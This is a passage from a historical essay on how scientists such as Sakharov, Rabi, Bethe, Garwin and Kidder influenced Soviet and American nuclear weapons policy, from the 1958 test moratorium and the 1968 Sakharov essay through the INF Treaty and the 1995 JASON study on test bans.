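He started with missile defense and the danger of nuclear war because he could claim expertise in them. Nuclear missiles were hugely destructive, fairly cheap and hard to stop, and he again called for a moratorium on defenses against them. He also warned of famine, ecological catastrophe and uncontrolled population growth. He thought the division of the world into hostile camps made all these dangers much worse.

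Sakharov's remedy was "convergence." Capitalist and socialist countries would adopt the better features of each other's systems and become open, democratic societies that could jointly manage common dangers. He thought this would take about 30 years. The Soviet Union would have to expose Stalin's crimes fully and let people obtain information and debate without fear. Without that freedom, he argued, demagogues could infect people with "mass myths" and lead them into dictatorship. He later called his vision "somewhat utopian."

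As an adviser, Sakharov had asked the government to give up particular tests and weapons. By 1968 he believed that peace also depended on how a government treated its own citizens, which he could not easily argue in a technical memorandum.

Sakharov let colleagues at the laboratory read the essay, allowed typed copies to circulate and sent one to Brezhnev. The KGB, the Soviet security police, had the text by the end of May. Its chairman, Yury Andropov, had Yulii Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head, try to persuade Sakharov to withdraw it. In memoir extracts that Time published as *Sakharov*, Sakharov describes giving Khariton the essay to read on a train. The next day Khariton called it awful. When Sakharov asked whether he meant the style, Khariton said he meant the content. Sakharov told him it was too late to withdraw it.

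Meanwhile the dissident Andrei Amalrik had given a copy of the essay to Karel van het Reve, the Moscow correspondent of the Dutch newspaper *Het Parool*. *Smuggling Samizdat*, by van Voren and Ostrovsky, describes how it left the Soviet Union. Van het Reve sent the first half of his translation with a traveler, and it appeared on 6 July. He was then able to read the second half to Amsterdam over the telephone for several hours, apparently because the KGB had no Dutch-speaking censor available. He also shared the essay with Ray Anderson of the *New York Times*. Anderson's editor thought it was a fake and at first printed only a summary. The *Times* published the whole essay on 22 July, and more than 18 million copies appeared around the world in 1968 and 1969.

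Moscow had agreed to talks on missile defenses a month before Sakharov's essay was published abroad, so its publication there cannot explain that decision. Andropov had circulated the essay among members of the Central Committee, but Bonner acknowledged that there was no evidence it had influenced them.

### Whether he left or was dismissed

Sakharov was at the weapons laboratory on 10 July when he heard on a foreign radio station that *Het Parool* had published his essay. To limit the damage, Slavsky suggested he declare that the foreign publication had appeared without his permission and did not reflect his views, but Sakharov refused. Soon afterwards Khariton told him that Slavsky wanted him "to remain in Moscow for the time being," which Sakharov called "tantamount to being fired." He lost access to secret work in August. The following May he accepted a research post at the Physics Institute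 in Moscow, where he had begun his career.

The authorities therefore dismissed him, but he had made it hard for them to do anything else. He had refused first to withdraw the essay and then to disown it, though either step could have protected his position. Yet he never carried out his 1962 threat to resign, and he seems to have hoped he could speak openly and stay. He addressed the essay partly to the country's leaders and was back at work when it came out.

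Sakharov's departure set the weapons program back less than it would have ten years earlier. The laboratory's leading theorists had finished their main task, and several were already turning to astrophysics.

### A dissident in Moscow and Gorky

Sakharov kept writing to the leadership after he lost his clearance, but now he could publish a letter if nobody answered it. In March 1970 he, the physicist Valentin Turchin and the historian Roy Medvedev sent Brezhnev a program for gradual democratization. None of the major scientists who had signed earlier appeals would join them. The leaders did not reply, so the three released the text. The KGB bugged Sakharov's apartment. He sent Brezhnev another memorandum in March 1971 and waited 15 months before making it public, according to *Sakharov's "Memorandum", June 1972* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1972).

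By then he was spending much of his time on individual cases. He helped found a human rights committee in 1970, attended the trials of dissidents and spoke to foreign journalists. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but the authorities would not let him go to Oslo, so Bonner spoke there on his behalf.

In January 1980, after he denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He still managed to send a long open letter on nuclear arms to the American physicist Sidney Drell in 1983. He went on hunger strikes, the longest to get Bonner permission to have heart surgery abroad, and the authorities repeatedly force-fed him. According to von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, the stress brought on three heart attacks.

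In October 1986 he wrote to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, asking for an end to his isolation. In his memoirs he quotes his promise to make no more public statements "apart from exceptional cases." On 9 December the Politburo member Yegor Ligachev, the KGB chairman Viktor Chebrikov and the Academy president Guri Marchuk recommended letting him return in a secret report, *Release Sakharov & Bonner*. They doubted he would stay out of human rights cases but hoped scientific work would keep him busy. They also judged that his return would have "fewer political costs" than his continued exile, partly because of the interest in him abroad. Gorbachev telephoned him that month to say he could come home. Sakharov replied that the government should free all political prisoners.

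### What other critics paid

Von Hippel writes that Sakharov's status as coinventor of the hydrogen bomb protected him. In 1966 a court sentenced the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuly Daniel to seven and five years in labor camps for publishing abroad under pseudonyms. Two years later Sakharov published abroad under his own name and lost his job. Amalrik, who had passed on the essay, later went to prison for his own book about the future of the Soviet Union.

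On 25 August 1968 eight people sat down on Red Square to protest against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The police beat one of them, Viktor Fainberg, so badly that he lost his front teeth, and the authorities sent him to a special psychiatric hospital. Five others were sentenced to imprisonment or exile. Sakharov had lost his job a few weeks before the protest but could still reach Andropov by telephone. When he warned against harsh sentences, Andropov said he did not expect them, but the call did not help the demonstrators.

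Anatoly Marchenko, a laborer who had written about the Soviet camps, died in December 1986 after a long hunger strike in prison, the day before the three officials signed their report on Sakharov. Both men had gone on hunger strike in protest, but only Sakharov had won a Nobel Prize and helped develop the hydrogen bomb.

Sakharov also suffered a great deal. He spent nearly seven years in Gorky, and in 1984 a court convicted Bonner of anti-Soviet activity and exiled her there too. But he never went to a labor camp, and the Physics Institute never fired him. He had also been rich by Soviet standards. In 1969 he gave away his savings of 139,000 rubles, more than an ordinary worker earned in a century, mostly for a cancer hospital and the Red Cross. Some months later he learned of a fund for the families of political prisoners and regretted the gift.

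### The speeches of February 1987

Gorbachev and President Reagan had come close to agreeing on large cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev offered the cuts only as a package with limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a partly space-based defense against ballistic missiles. Reagan would not accept the limits, so they reached no agreement on the cuts.

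Less than two months after his release, Sakharov spoke at an international forum in Moscow on 14 to 16 February 1987 and argued for dropping the package. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, the text he gave to Time, he called SDI a "Maginot line in space," after the French fortifications that German armies went around in 1940. He argued that the Soviet Union could destroy SDI's space stations with cheaper weapons or overwhelm the system with decoys and extra warheads.

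Supporters of the package objected that if the Soviet Union first cut its missiles and the United States then deployed SDI, a defense too weak to stop the existing Soviet arsenal might stop the smaller one. Sakharov answered that Congress would probably not pay for SDI while disarmament was under way. If it did, he said, the Soviet Union could halt its cuts, build mobile missiles and develop weapons against the space stations. This would cost about as much as continuing the arms race, which the package was leading to anyway.

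He had called for a moratorium on missile defenses in 1967, and he still thought they damaged stability. But he no longer feared that a defense would make a first strike safe, because the same countermeasures would help a retaliatory strike get through. In both years he advised the Soviet leadership to accept terms the Americans were offering.

Two Soviet experts argued against Sakharov at length, including Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out his argument against the package.

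### Gorbachev's decision

On 26 February the Politburo decided to separate medium-range missiles from the package, and Gorbachev announced the change two days later. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States destroyed 846.

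The evidence for Sakharov's influence is largely the timing and Gorbachev's own account. Von Hippel, who helped organize the forum, presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev in a speech at the Kremlin. Later that year Gorbachev wrote in his book *Perestroika* that the forum had made a great impression on him, and that after he discussed it with the Politburo, they decided to "untie the Reykjavik package." But the passage von Hippel quotes does not name Sakharov, and Gorbachev was also writing for foreign readers, who would like the idea that he had listened to scientists.

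Gorbachev had another source for Sakharov's views. On 11 February von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, visited Sakharov's apartment. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and go ahead with cuts, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. The underlined passages that von Hippel describes are about Soviet and American warheads and a possible trip to the United States, not the package. It is also unclear when Gorbachev received the transcript. A list of documents in the Bukovsky Archive's *March 1987* dates the covering note 1 January, before the conversation.

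Internal Soviet papers suggest that other people influenced Gorbachev. In early February a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow, and some of them told the chief of the Soviet General Staff that the package made progress impossible. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev analyzed the visit in a long memorandum and urged him to untie the package. Yakovlev hardly discussed whether SDI would work. He argued that Reagan was politically weak and that little time remained to reach agreements with him, and pointed out that a dramatic offer would offset the bad publicity from the Soviet nuclear test due the next day. Gorbachev and his foreign minister used very similar arguments in the Politburo.

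In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton note that the writer Frances FitzGerald credited Sakharov's speech with "breaking the spell" of the package, but they find evidence in the documents that others did so. As early as March 1986, Gorbachev had told the Politburo to stop being afraid of SDI. Velikhov and the physicist Roald Sagdeev had helped convince him that it was technically unsound. Velikhov had therefore helped make the case for untying the package, even though he argued publicly with Sakharov at the forum.

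Gorbachev also took only part of Sakharov's advice. Sakharov wanted cuts in long-range missiles, too, to go ahead without an agreement on SDI, but in October 1987 Gorbachev was still asking for a ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty as part of a deal on those missiles.

Gorbachev would probably have made the same decision that month if Sakharov had still been in Gorky. Sakharov may have made the decision easier to defend, since a designer of the hydrogen bomb was saying the concession was safe. But Soviet newspaper readers did not learn that he had said so, which limited how much he could help.

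### His results inside and outside

Sakharov's clearest effects on nuclear weapons came while he was an insider. He removed most of the fission from the 50-megaton test of 1961 and helped get a proposal for a partial test ban to Khrushchev. But he lost most of his arguments inside the program, including the one over missile defenses in 1967. No known decision about weapons after 1968 clearly changed because of him. Insiders again had more influence in 1987. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, call Velikhov's achievements in reducing the nuclear threat "unparalleled."

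By then Sakharov no longer had inside knowledge, and he told the forum that he was relying on publications and might not know some details. People listened because of his weapons work and what he had suffered. His weapons work had mattered even more in 1968, when few people abroad knew his name. Van het Reve saw at once that an attack on Soviet policy by a leading nuclear physicist was unique, and Sakharov thought Western readers welcomed it partly because they expected physicists in his line of work to be hawks.

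He had earned most of that standing by 1956, having twice received the country's highest civilian honor and contributed key ideas to both types of Soviet hydrogen bomb. If he had left then, he would still have been one of the bomb's inventors, but he would have had little chance of a public hearing, because the human rights movement and its network for copying banned writings developed only in the 1960s. Staying in the program from 1963 to 1968 added less to his reputation, but it kept him close to the dispute over missile defenses, which led him to write the essay.

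Outside the program, Sakharov achieved more on human rights. In late December 1986, just after he returned to Moscow, the KGB proposed pardoning some dissidents if they stopped their activities. Sakharov pressed the government to go further. In January 1988 he met Gorbachev and gave him a list of people still in prison. Gorbachev warned against going too quickly but had an aide take the list, and a year later Sakharov could say that most prisoners of conscience were free.

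In 1989 Sakharov won a seat in the new Congress of People's Deputies, where he campaigned to repeal the article of the constitution that gave the Communist Party its leading role. He spoke for the repeal again on 14 December and died that evening. The Congress repealed the article three months later.

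## American advisers from the test ban to the end of testing, 1957 to 1996

Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, but Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had also opposed the hydrogen bomb, kept theirs. By the end of 1957 both sat on a committee that could advise President Eisenhower directly on whether to stop testing nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower responded by appointing James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He also moved an existing group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. This gave Eisenhower a source of advice other than Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), who wanted to keep testing. In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, a summary of the technical issues behind a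 test ban, Killian pointed out that he had not coordinated it with the AEC or the Departments of State and Defense.

### Freezing the American lead

Rabi made the case to Eisenhower on 29 October 1957, with Strauss in the room. According to *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), in the State Department series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Rabi believed that Soviet missile warheads would have the same flaw as early American ones. A high-altitude nuclear explosion within several miles of such a warhead could set it off too early and too weakly. Rabi's group wanted to build a defense on this principle. It also wanted the government to study an immediate halt to testing, before the Soviets found the flaw. If tests went on, Rabi said, American weapons would improve but the Soviets would catch up.

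Eisenhower answered that he had often said the same thing, that a country in the lead should agree to stop testing "in order to freeze our advantage." But he had recently rejected an early halt, and he worried about explaining a sudden reversal to the public and the allies.

Eisenhower was already inclined to stop testing, partly because of Rabi. *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, from the history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, cites an August 1956 conversation in which Eisenhower told Strauss that the country could accept a ban, since Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. In June 1957, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence swayed him against a ban by promising clean bombs. Rabi later told Eisenhower that listening to them had been a great mistake.

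In 1949 Rabi had called the hydrogen bomb evil in any light. In 1957 he argued from military advantage. A president could use that argument much more easily, but it would hold only as long as the United States was ahead.

The committee also strengthened the American arsenal. A secret record of its first eighteen months (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959) lists advice to speed up work on solid rocket fuel, proposals for better early warning of attack and plans for hunting submarines. The committee had also promoted a study that led to Argus, a series of nuclear explosions high above the earth in 1958. Its members could tell Eisenhower that the country would be safe without more tests partly because they were helping to improve American missiles.

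### Bethe's panel

In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests, and what each country would lose if testing stopped. Bethe chaired the panel, whose other members came from the weapons laboratories, the AEC, the Air Force, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). This membership made it hard to dismiss the panel's findings as the work of opponents of the bomb.

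Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect, but underground tests were not. The panel estimated in *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* that about 2,500 shocks a year in the Soviet Union and China would exceed a certain strength, which is still classified. With about 45 well-placed seismic stations, analysts could recognize 88 percent of them as earthquakes. The other 300 or so might be bombs, and inspectors would have to drill at the site for radioactive samples to find out. The panel wanted about 70 stations of all kinds inside the two countries, mobile inspection teams and the right to fly over some areas. It thought that with these measures in place, the Soviets could not much improve any weapons except small ones through secret testing without a great risk of being caught.

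The panel compared American and Soviet warheads by weight class, which no outsider could have done. It expected the United States to lead in nearly all classes by the end of the year, though the Soviets would have what they needed for most of their major military purposes. Its members could not agree whether a halt to testing would be a net military advantage. An official overview, *Summary of Print Volume III*, describes the panel as supporting a suspension of tests, but the panel made no recommendation.

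The President's Science Advisory Committee met at an air base in Puerto Rico in April 1958 and concluded that only a halt to testing would preserve American technical superiority for at least several years. It advised seeking an agreement as soon as that summer's planned tests, called Hardtack, were over.

### The Geneva experts and the halt of 1958

By then the Soviet Union had announced that it would stop testing, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was looking for a reply. On 26 April he met with Killian, Strauss, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles and several elder statesmen. The record, enclosed with *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), shows Strauss and Quarles arguing that the country still needed tests, above all for defensive missiles and clean warheads. Killian questioned whether the country needed five more years of testing for "marginal improvements."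 Dulles feared losing Japan, Germany and Britain as allies, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the cost of moral isolation."

Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides first work out how to monitor a ban. They met in Geneva that July and August. James Fisk, a member of the Science Advisory Committee, led the American delegation.

The main difficulty was telling a buried explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station is away from the source. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is away from the source at some stations and toward it at others. When the shock is weak, background vibration hides that first movement, so a network needs many stations close to the source.

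The experts proposed about 170 control posts. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that they expected the posts to detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The experts left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors.

Teller and the AEC commissioner Willard Libby tried to head off a complete halt to testing. In a late July message, they suggested either limiting the fallout each country could release in a year or banning fallout beyond the test sites and letting everyone test underground. State Department officials listed six objections in a paper enclosed with *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*. Most were diplomatic, but in one they cited the committee's studies to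 argue that the plan would not freeze the American lead. When asked, Killian said which policy suited which aim and left the choice to the President.

On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, and to begin talks on a permanent ban. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he stressed that Soviet scientists had agreed effective supervision was technically possible. All three countries hurried through more tests that autumn and then stopped.

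In 1954 Eisenhower had wanted a halt for much the same diplomatic reasons but had given way to Strauss and the military. Besides the committee, two things had changed by 1958: the Soviets had stopped testing first, and Strauss had been replaced at the AEC by John McCone, who did not want a confrontation with the President. Strauss came back to argue against the halt in person on 20 August, but this time Eisenhower replied that the AEC's position offered nothing but "an arms race into the indefinite future." He already wanted to stop testing, and the scientists gave him an answer to the officials who told him it was unsafe.

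### Pressure from outside

Fallout from the American test of March 1954 frightened people around the world, and each new series of tests renewed their fear. Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries.

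Most of the men advising Eisenhower did not share the concern about harm from fallout. Killian told the April meeting that fallout from the Hardtack tests would not be dangerous in itself, but would give opponents a chance to play up the hazard. Sakharov was then calculating how many people each megaton would harm, and Pauling was making similar estimates. Killian's committee based its case for a halt to testing on the military balance.

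Yet the outsiders created much of the political problem that the halt was meant to solve. Dulles and Eisenhower both thought the real danger was nuclear weapons, not tests, but that the public demanded a halt to testing. In 1959 Eisenhower came to believe that worldwide anger would eventually force the United States to end atmospheric tests with or without an agreement. Pauling could not have told him whether the Soviets would be able to cheat. Nearly everything the committee wrote was secret, so it could not have made a halt popular.

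### Bad data and the big hole

The technical case began to weaken within weeks. American underground tests in October 1958, known as Hardtack II, produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed. Air Force analysts concluded that the Geneva network would work as promised only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five or more. The Science Advisory Committee publicly summarized these findings in January 1959. Dulles foresaw that the Soviets would consider this a breach of faith, and they refused to reopen the technical questions.

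The analysts were partly wrong because they had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and so how many suspicious shocks inspectors would have to check. The Soviets challenged the numbers, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but according to Burr and Montford the work was so highly classified that the mistake went undiscovered for several years. Secrecy usually gave insiders an advantage over their critics, but in this case it kept them from finding an error that outside seismologists might have caught.

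Teller had meanwhile been arguing that a country could muffle its tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong shock. If it explodes in the middle of a very large cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough that the rock springs back, and much less energy goes into the seismic wave. The President's next science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower in July 1959 that a cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of 200:

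100 kilotons ÷ 200 = 0.5 kilotons

He also estimated from the faulty data that about 1,700 Soviet earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests."

Robert Bacher of Caltech, who had studied the idea for the government, was skeptical that a nuclear test could be hidden by muffling it in a large underground cavity. A ten-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic meters, the volume of a sphere about 125 meters across. Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired a panel on detecting tests in space, later wrote in the APS Forum on Physics & Society that the theory was undeniably correct. The problem was digging such a hole unnoticed and keeping it from collapsing. A small American test in a salt cavity in 1966 confirmed that muffling works, reducing the signal by a factor of about 70.

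The physics therefore supported Teller's position, but a treaty could miss some tests and still work if it made cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Bethe's panel had already reported a CIA estimate that a Soviet government with an overriding need to test would probably renounce the halt openly. In August 1960 Bethe wrote in *The Atlantic* that he believed the Soviets were sincere and did "not intend to cheat." After they resumed testing a year later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) cited his statement as a scientist's political misjudgment. Bethe had overestimated how long Soviet restraint would last. But the Soviets resumed openly, much as the CIA had predicted, announcing their return to testing and conducting it in the atmosphere, and they broke no treaty because none was in force.

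### From a complete ban to a partial one

Kistiakowsky tried to rescue the talks in early 1960 by proposing to ban only explosions large enough for the network to identify, while scientists from both sides worked on detecting smaller ones. The Soviets agreed on the condition that small tests stop too, and the two sides came close to agreement. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where leaders were to settle the remaining differences collapsed.

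President Kennedy inherited the test ban talks and the pressure to end the testing moratorium. In the summer of 1961 Panofsky led a study for him that found no urgent technical need to test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attacked the study, and Kennedy was still hesitating when the Soviets resumed testing on 1 September.

Bethe then led a panel that analyzed debris and other evidence from the new Soviet tests. It found that the Soviets were catching up and had moved ahead in some respects. This finding weighed heavily in Kennedy's decision to resume atmospheric testing, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. Bethe opposed resuming the tests, but officials who disagreed with him used his panel's finding to support them. In January 1962 he told a New York audience that Americans already knew so much about nuclear weapons that "there is very little to learn" (N.Z. Press Association, *Value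 Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*).

The talks on a complete ban stalled over the number of yearly inspections. American negotiators started at 20 and later treated eight to ten as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He hated the idea of inspections, and told the British ambassador that Western scientists who wanted them were trying to bring spies into his country. The gap had narrowed to perhaps three inspections a year, but the Senate probably would not have approved a treaty with only five. The Joint Chiefs, whose support Kennedy needed, opposed a complete ban.

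The scientists had helped to put inspection at the center of the talks. Their work in 1958 had made a test ban respectable by showing that it could be policed, but opponents could then reopen that question with each new doubt about seismic signals. Without that work, there would probably have been no serious talks, because neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy would have accepted a ban that relied on trust.

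The remaining option was a partial ban, which needed no inspectors. McCone had pressed for one early in 1959, and the United States first proposed a version that April. Khrushchev took it up in the summer of 1963, a few months after Sakharov had helped send him a similar suggestion. Kennedy wanted the ban mainly to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and above all he wanted to put pressure on China. The advisers had little to do with these last steps.

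The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 closely resembled the second option that Teller and Libby had offered in 1958, which ruled out fallout abroad but allowed unrestricted testing underground. Teller testified against the treaty anyway. The Joint Chiefs accepted it in return for promises that included continued testing, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

### Testing after the treaty

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests from 1945 to 1992, according to War on the Rocks. About 330 came before the 1963 test ban treaty and more than 700 after it. The Soviet Union carried out roughly 220 before and 490 after. Both countries averaged more tests per year after the treaty than before it.

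The treaty still did a great deal of good. It largely ended American, Soviet and British fallout in 1963, though France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. But Rabi and Bethe had wanted to stop the development of new weapons, which the treaty did not do. It may even have made a complete ban harder to win, because the public worried less about tests it could no longer see.

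### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the spring of 1966 Freeman Dyson, a physicist at Princeton, heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using a nuclear weapon in Vietnam now and then to keep the enemy uncertain. Dyson belonged to JASON, a group of academic scientists who spent their summers on secret studies for the government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the remark appalled him and three colleagues, the physicists Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright and the chemist Robert Gomer. They decided to study the idea systematically.

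Dyson, Gomer and colleagues finished *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* in March 1967. They wrote it as a military analysis, without moral objections. They asked what nuclear weapons could do to the enemy's forces, and then what the enemy could do in return. American troops and supplies were concentrated in a few large bases, while the guerrillas were scattered. If the Soviet Union or China gave the guerrillas a few nuclear weapons, the Americans would be a much better target. They also warned that guerrillas elsewhere might later acquire such weapons.

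They judged that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic," according to extracts in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*. They expected that even in Asia almost every government would condemn it, and that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. In *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, Kucia quotes their overall finding that the political harm would outweigh the military advantage.

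Critics without a clearance could make the political argument, and many did. The four scientists could add classified details of American weapons and deployments, and they could address planners in the planners' own terms. But no known decision depended on their study. In early 1968, during the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh, officers secretly began planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons. President Johnson canceled the planning as soon as he learned of it, according to 19FortyFive, a defense news site. There is no sign that he needed the study to reach that decision. The study may have discouraged some lower-ranking officials from proposing nuclear use, but that would leave little evidence. The public could not read the study until 2003, 19 years after the Nautilus Institute had asked for it.

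### Garwin and Bethe against missile defense

The argument over missile defense went differently because the insiders took it to the public. The Science Advisory Committee began studying such defenses in January 1958 and soon identified the problem of decoys. By 1960 most government scientists thought the Army's Nike-Zeus system would be useless for protecting the population, and Eisenhower and later Kennedy declined to deploy it. In January 1967 the science advisers of three presidents told Johnson that a defense against a Soviet attack would not work. But Congress and the military wanted one, an election was coming, and that September the government announced Sentinel, a smaller system to protect cities against a future Chinese attack.

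Richard Garwin and Bethe replied in the March 1968 issue of *Scientific American*, using only unclassified facts. Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had turned the Teller-Ulam idea into a design for the first hydrogen bomb test when he was 23, and had later served on the Science Advisory Committee.

Garwin and Bethe explained that outside the atmosphere there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can hide a warhead in one balloon and release many empty ones, or scatter clouds of fine wire that reflect radar. When these objects fall back into the atmosphere, the air slows the light ones more than the warhead, but by then the defender has only seconds left. The attacker can also blind the radar by exploding a warhead high up, which knocks electrons loose from the air that absorb and bend radar waves. All these measures are cheap compared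 with interceptors. Garwin and Bethe thought that even China could manage them, and that the Soviet Union would respond to Sentinel by building more missiles.

The Pentagon would already have known all this, since its engineers were developing decoys for American missiles, but it was new to most members of Congress. Officials could hardly tell Bethe and Garwin, who had access to secret data, that the data proved them wrong, as they could have told an outside physicist who had worked out how the balloons would function from first principles.

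People near Boston, Chicago and Seattle had meanwhile learned that the Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. Local scientists helped them organize. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the system away from the cities and assigned it to protect missile silos instead. An amendment to stop it altogether failed in the Senate that August on a 50–50 vote. Three years later the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few defensive sites, and the one American site ran for only a few months.

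The residents were probably more afraid of warheads in their neighborhood than of decoys in space, and Johnson had proposed talks on limiting defenses before the article appeared, so Garwin and Bethe did not start the opposition or the effort to reach a treaty. But sound private advice had failed to stop Sentinel. After the same argument became public, half the Senate voted against the program, and both men continued to advise the government.

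### Did old weapons need testing?

By the 1980s, detection had improved and the Soviet Union was pressing for a complete ban. American supporters of testing now relied more on the argument that weapons age and that nobody could be sure they still worked without test explosions. Their evidence was a secret history of defects in particular warheads. J. W. Rosengren had drawn on it in a 1983 report in favor of testing, and few people outside the laboratories could check his claims.

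Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller had helped to found, reviewed Rosengren's cases and was not persuaded. He answered in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* that if the stockpile did contain weapons that designers had never thoroughly tested, the laboratories should identify them and correct the problem.

In 1987 Senator Edward Kennedy and five congressmen asked Livermore's director to let Kidder study whether past defects showed that tests were necessary, or whether inspecting weapons and rebuilding worn parts would be enough. Kidder thought inspection and rebuilding would be enough if Congress set aside money for the work. The official record of his report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, notes the funding recommendation. The laboratory's managers, who like Kidder had full access to the secrets, defended testing in their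 own *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, issued the same month.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder* lists two more studies from 1991, in which Kidder estimated how many tests it would take to add modern safety features, such as protection against accidental explosion, to the remaining weapons. His estimates changed the question from whether to test to how many tests were left to do.

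In 1992 Congress passed an amendment named after Senator Mark Hatfield. It stopped testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly for safety, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the amendment but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted. The Cold War was over and Moscow had stopped testing the year before, so Congress had strong reasons to act even without Kidder's work. His work mattered because the laboratories' main remaining argument was technical, and members who wanted a ban could cite a weapons physicist against it. The limit of 15 tests also reflects the kind of calculation Kidder had made.

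President Clinton then had to decide whether to use the 15 tests. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (von Hippel and Kurakawa, 2020), Frank von Hippel describes a 1993 meeting with Hazel O'Leary, the new secretary of energy, that he believes helped lead to Clinton's decision. That July Clinton extended the halt, and the 15 tests never took place. In *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995), von Hippel recalled that he had worked on arms control for 20 years without a clearance. An outsider could be very useful at this stage, but his case depended on facts that insiders like Kidder had brought out.

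### The JASON study of 1995

Clinton wanted a treaty to ban all tests, but officials disagreed over whether it should cover very small ones. The Department of Energy asked JASON to study the question. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired the study, and the participants included Garwin, Dyson and several veteran weapons designers, among them Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos.

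In *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues drew on the record of more than 1,000 American tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. They concluded that the country could have high confidence in its weapons. Past defects that had required tests to resolve came mainly from incomplete design work, which the laboratories had since corrected.

They then considered what tests of different sizes could add. A modern weapon starts with a small boosted fission bomb, the primary, which sets off the second, thermonuclear stage. Designers learn little about an aging weapon from a test unless the explosion is large enough to ignite the deuterium and tritium gas inside the primary.

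| Size of the explosion | What it could show | The panel's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 pounds of TNT | Whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion | No present or expected need; the weapon must be altered drastically for the test |
| Up to 100 tons | Fission before the gas ignites | A partial and possibly misleading guide |
| Up to about 500 tons | Ignition of the gas and the start of boosting | Useful only if tests continued indefinitely |
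| More than about 10,000 tons | The full primary and ignition of the second stage | Possibly necessary to prove the repair of a very serious defect |

The strongest case for an exception to the ban was for 500-ton tests. But a few such tests in the 1990s would reveal nothing about parts rebuilt in 2020, so the country would have to keep testing forever, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. If a very serious defect appeared, small tests would not be enough, and the United States could withdraw under the standard clause that lets a country leave a treaty when its supreme interests require it.

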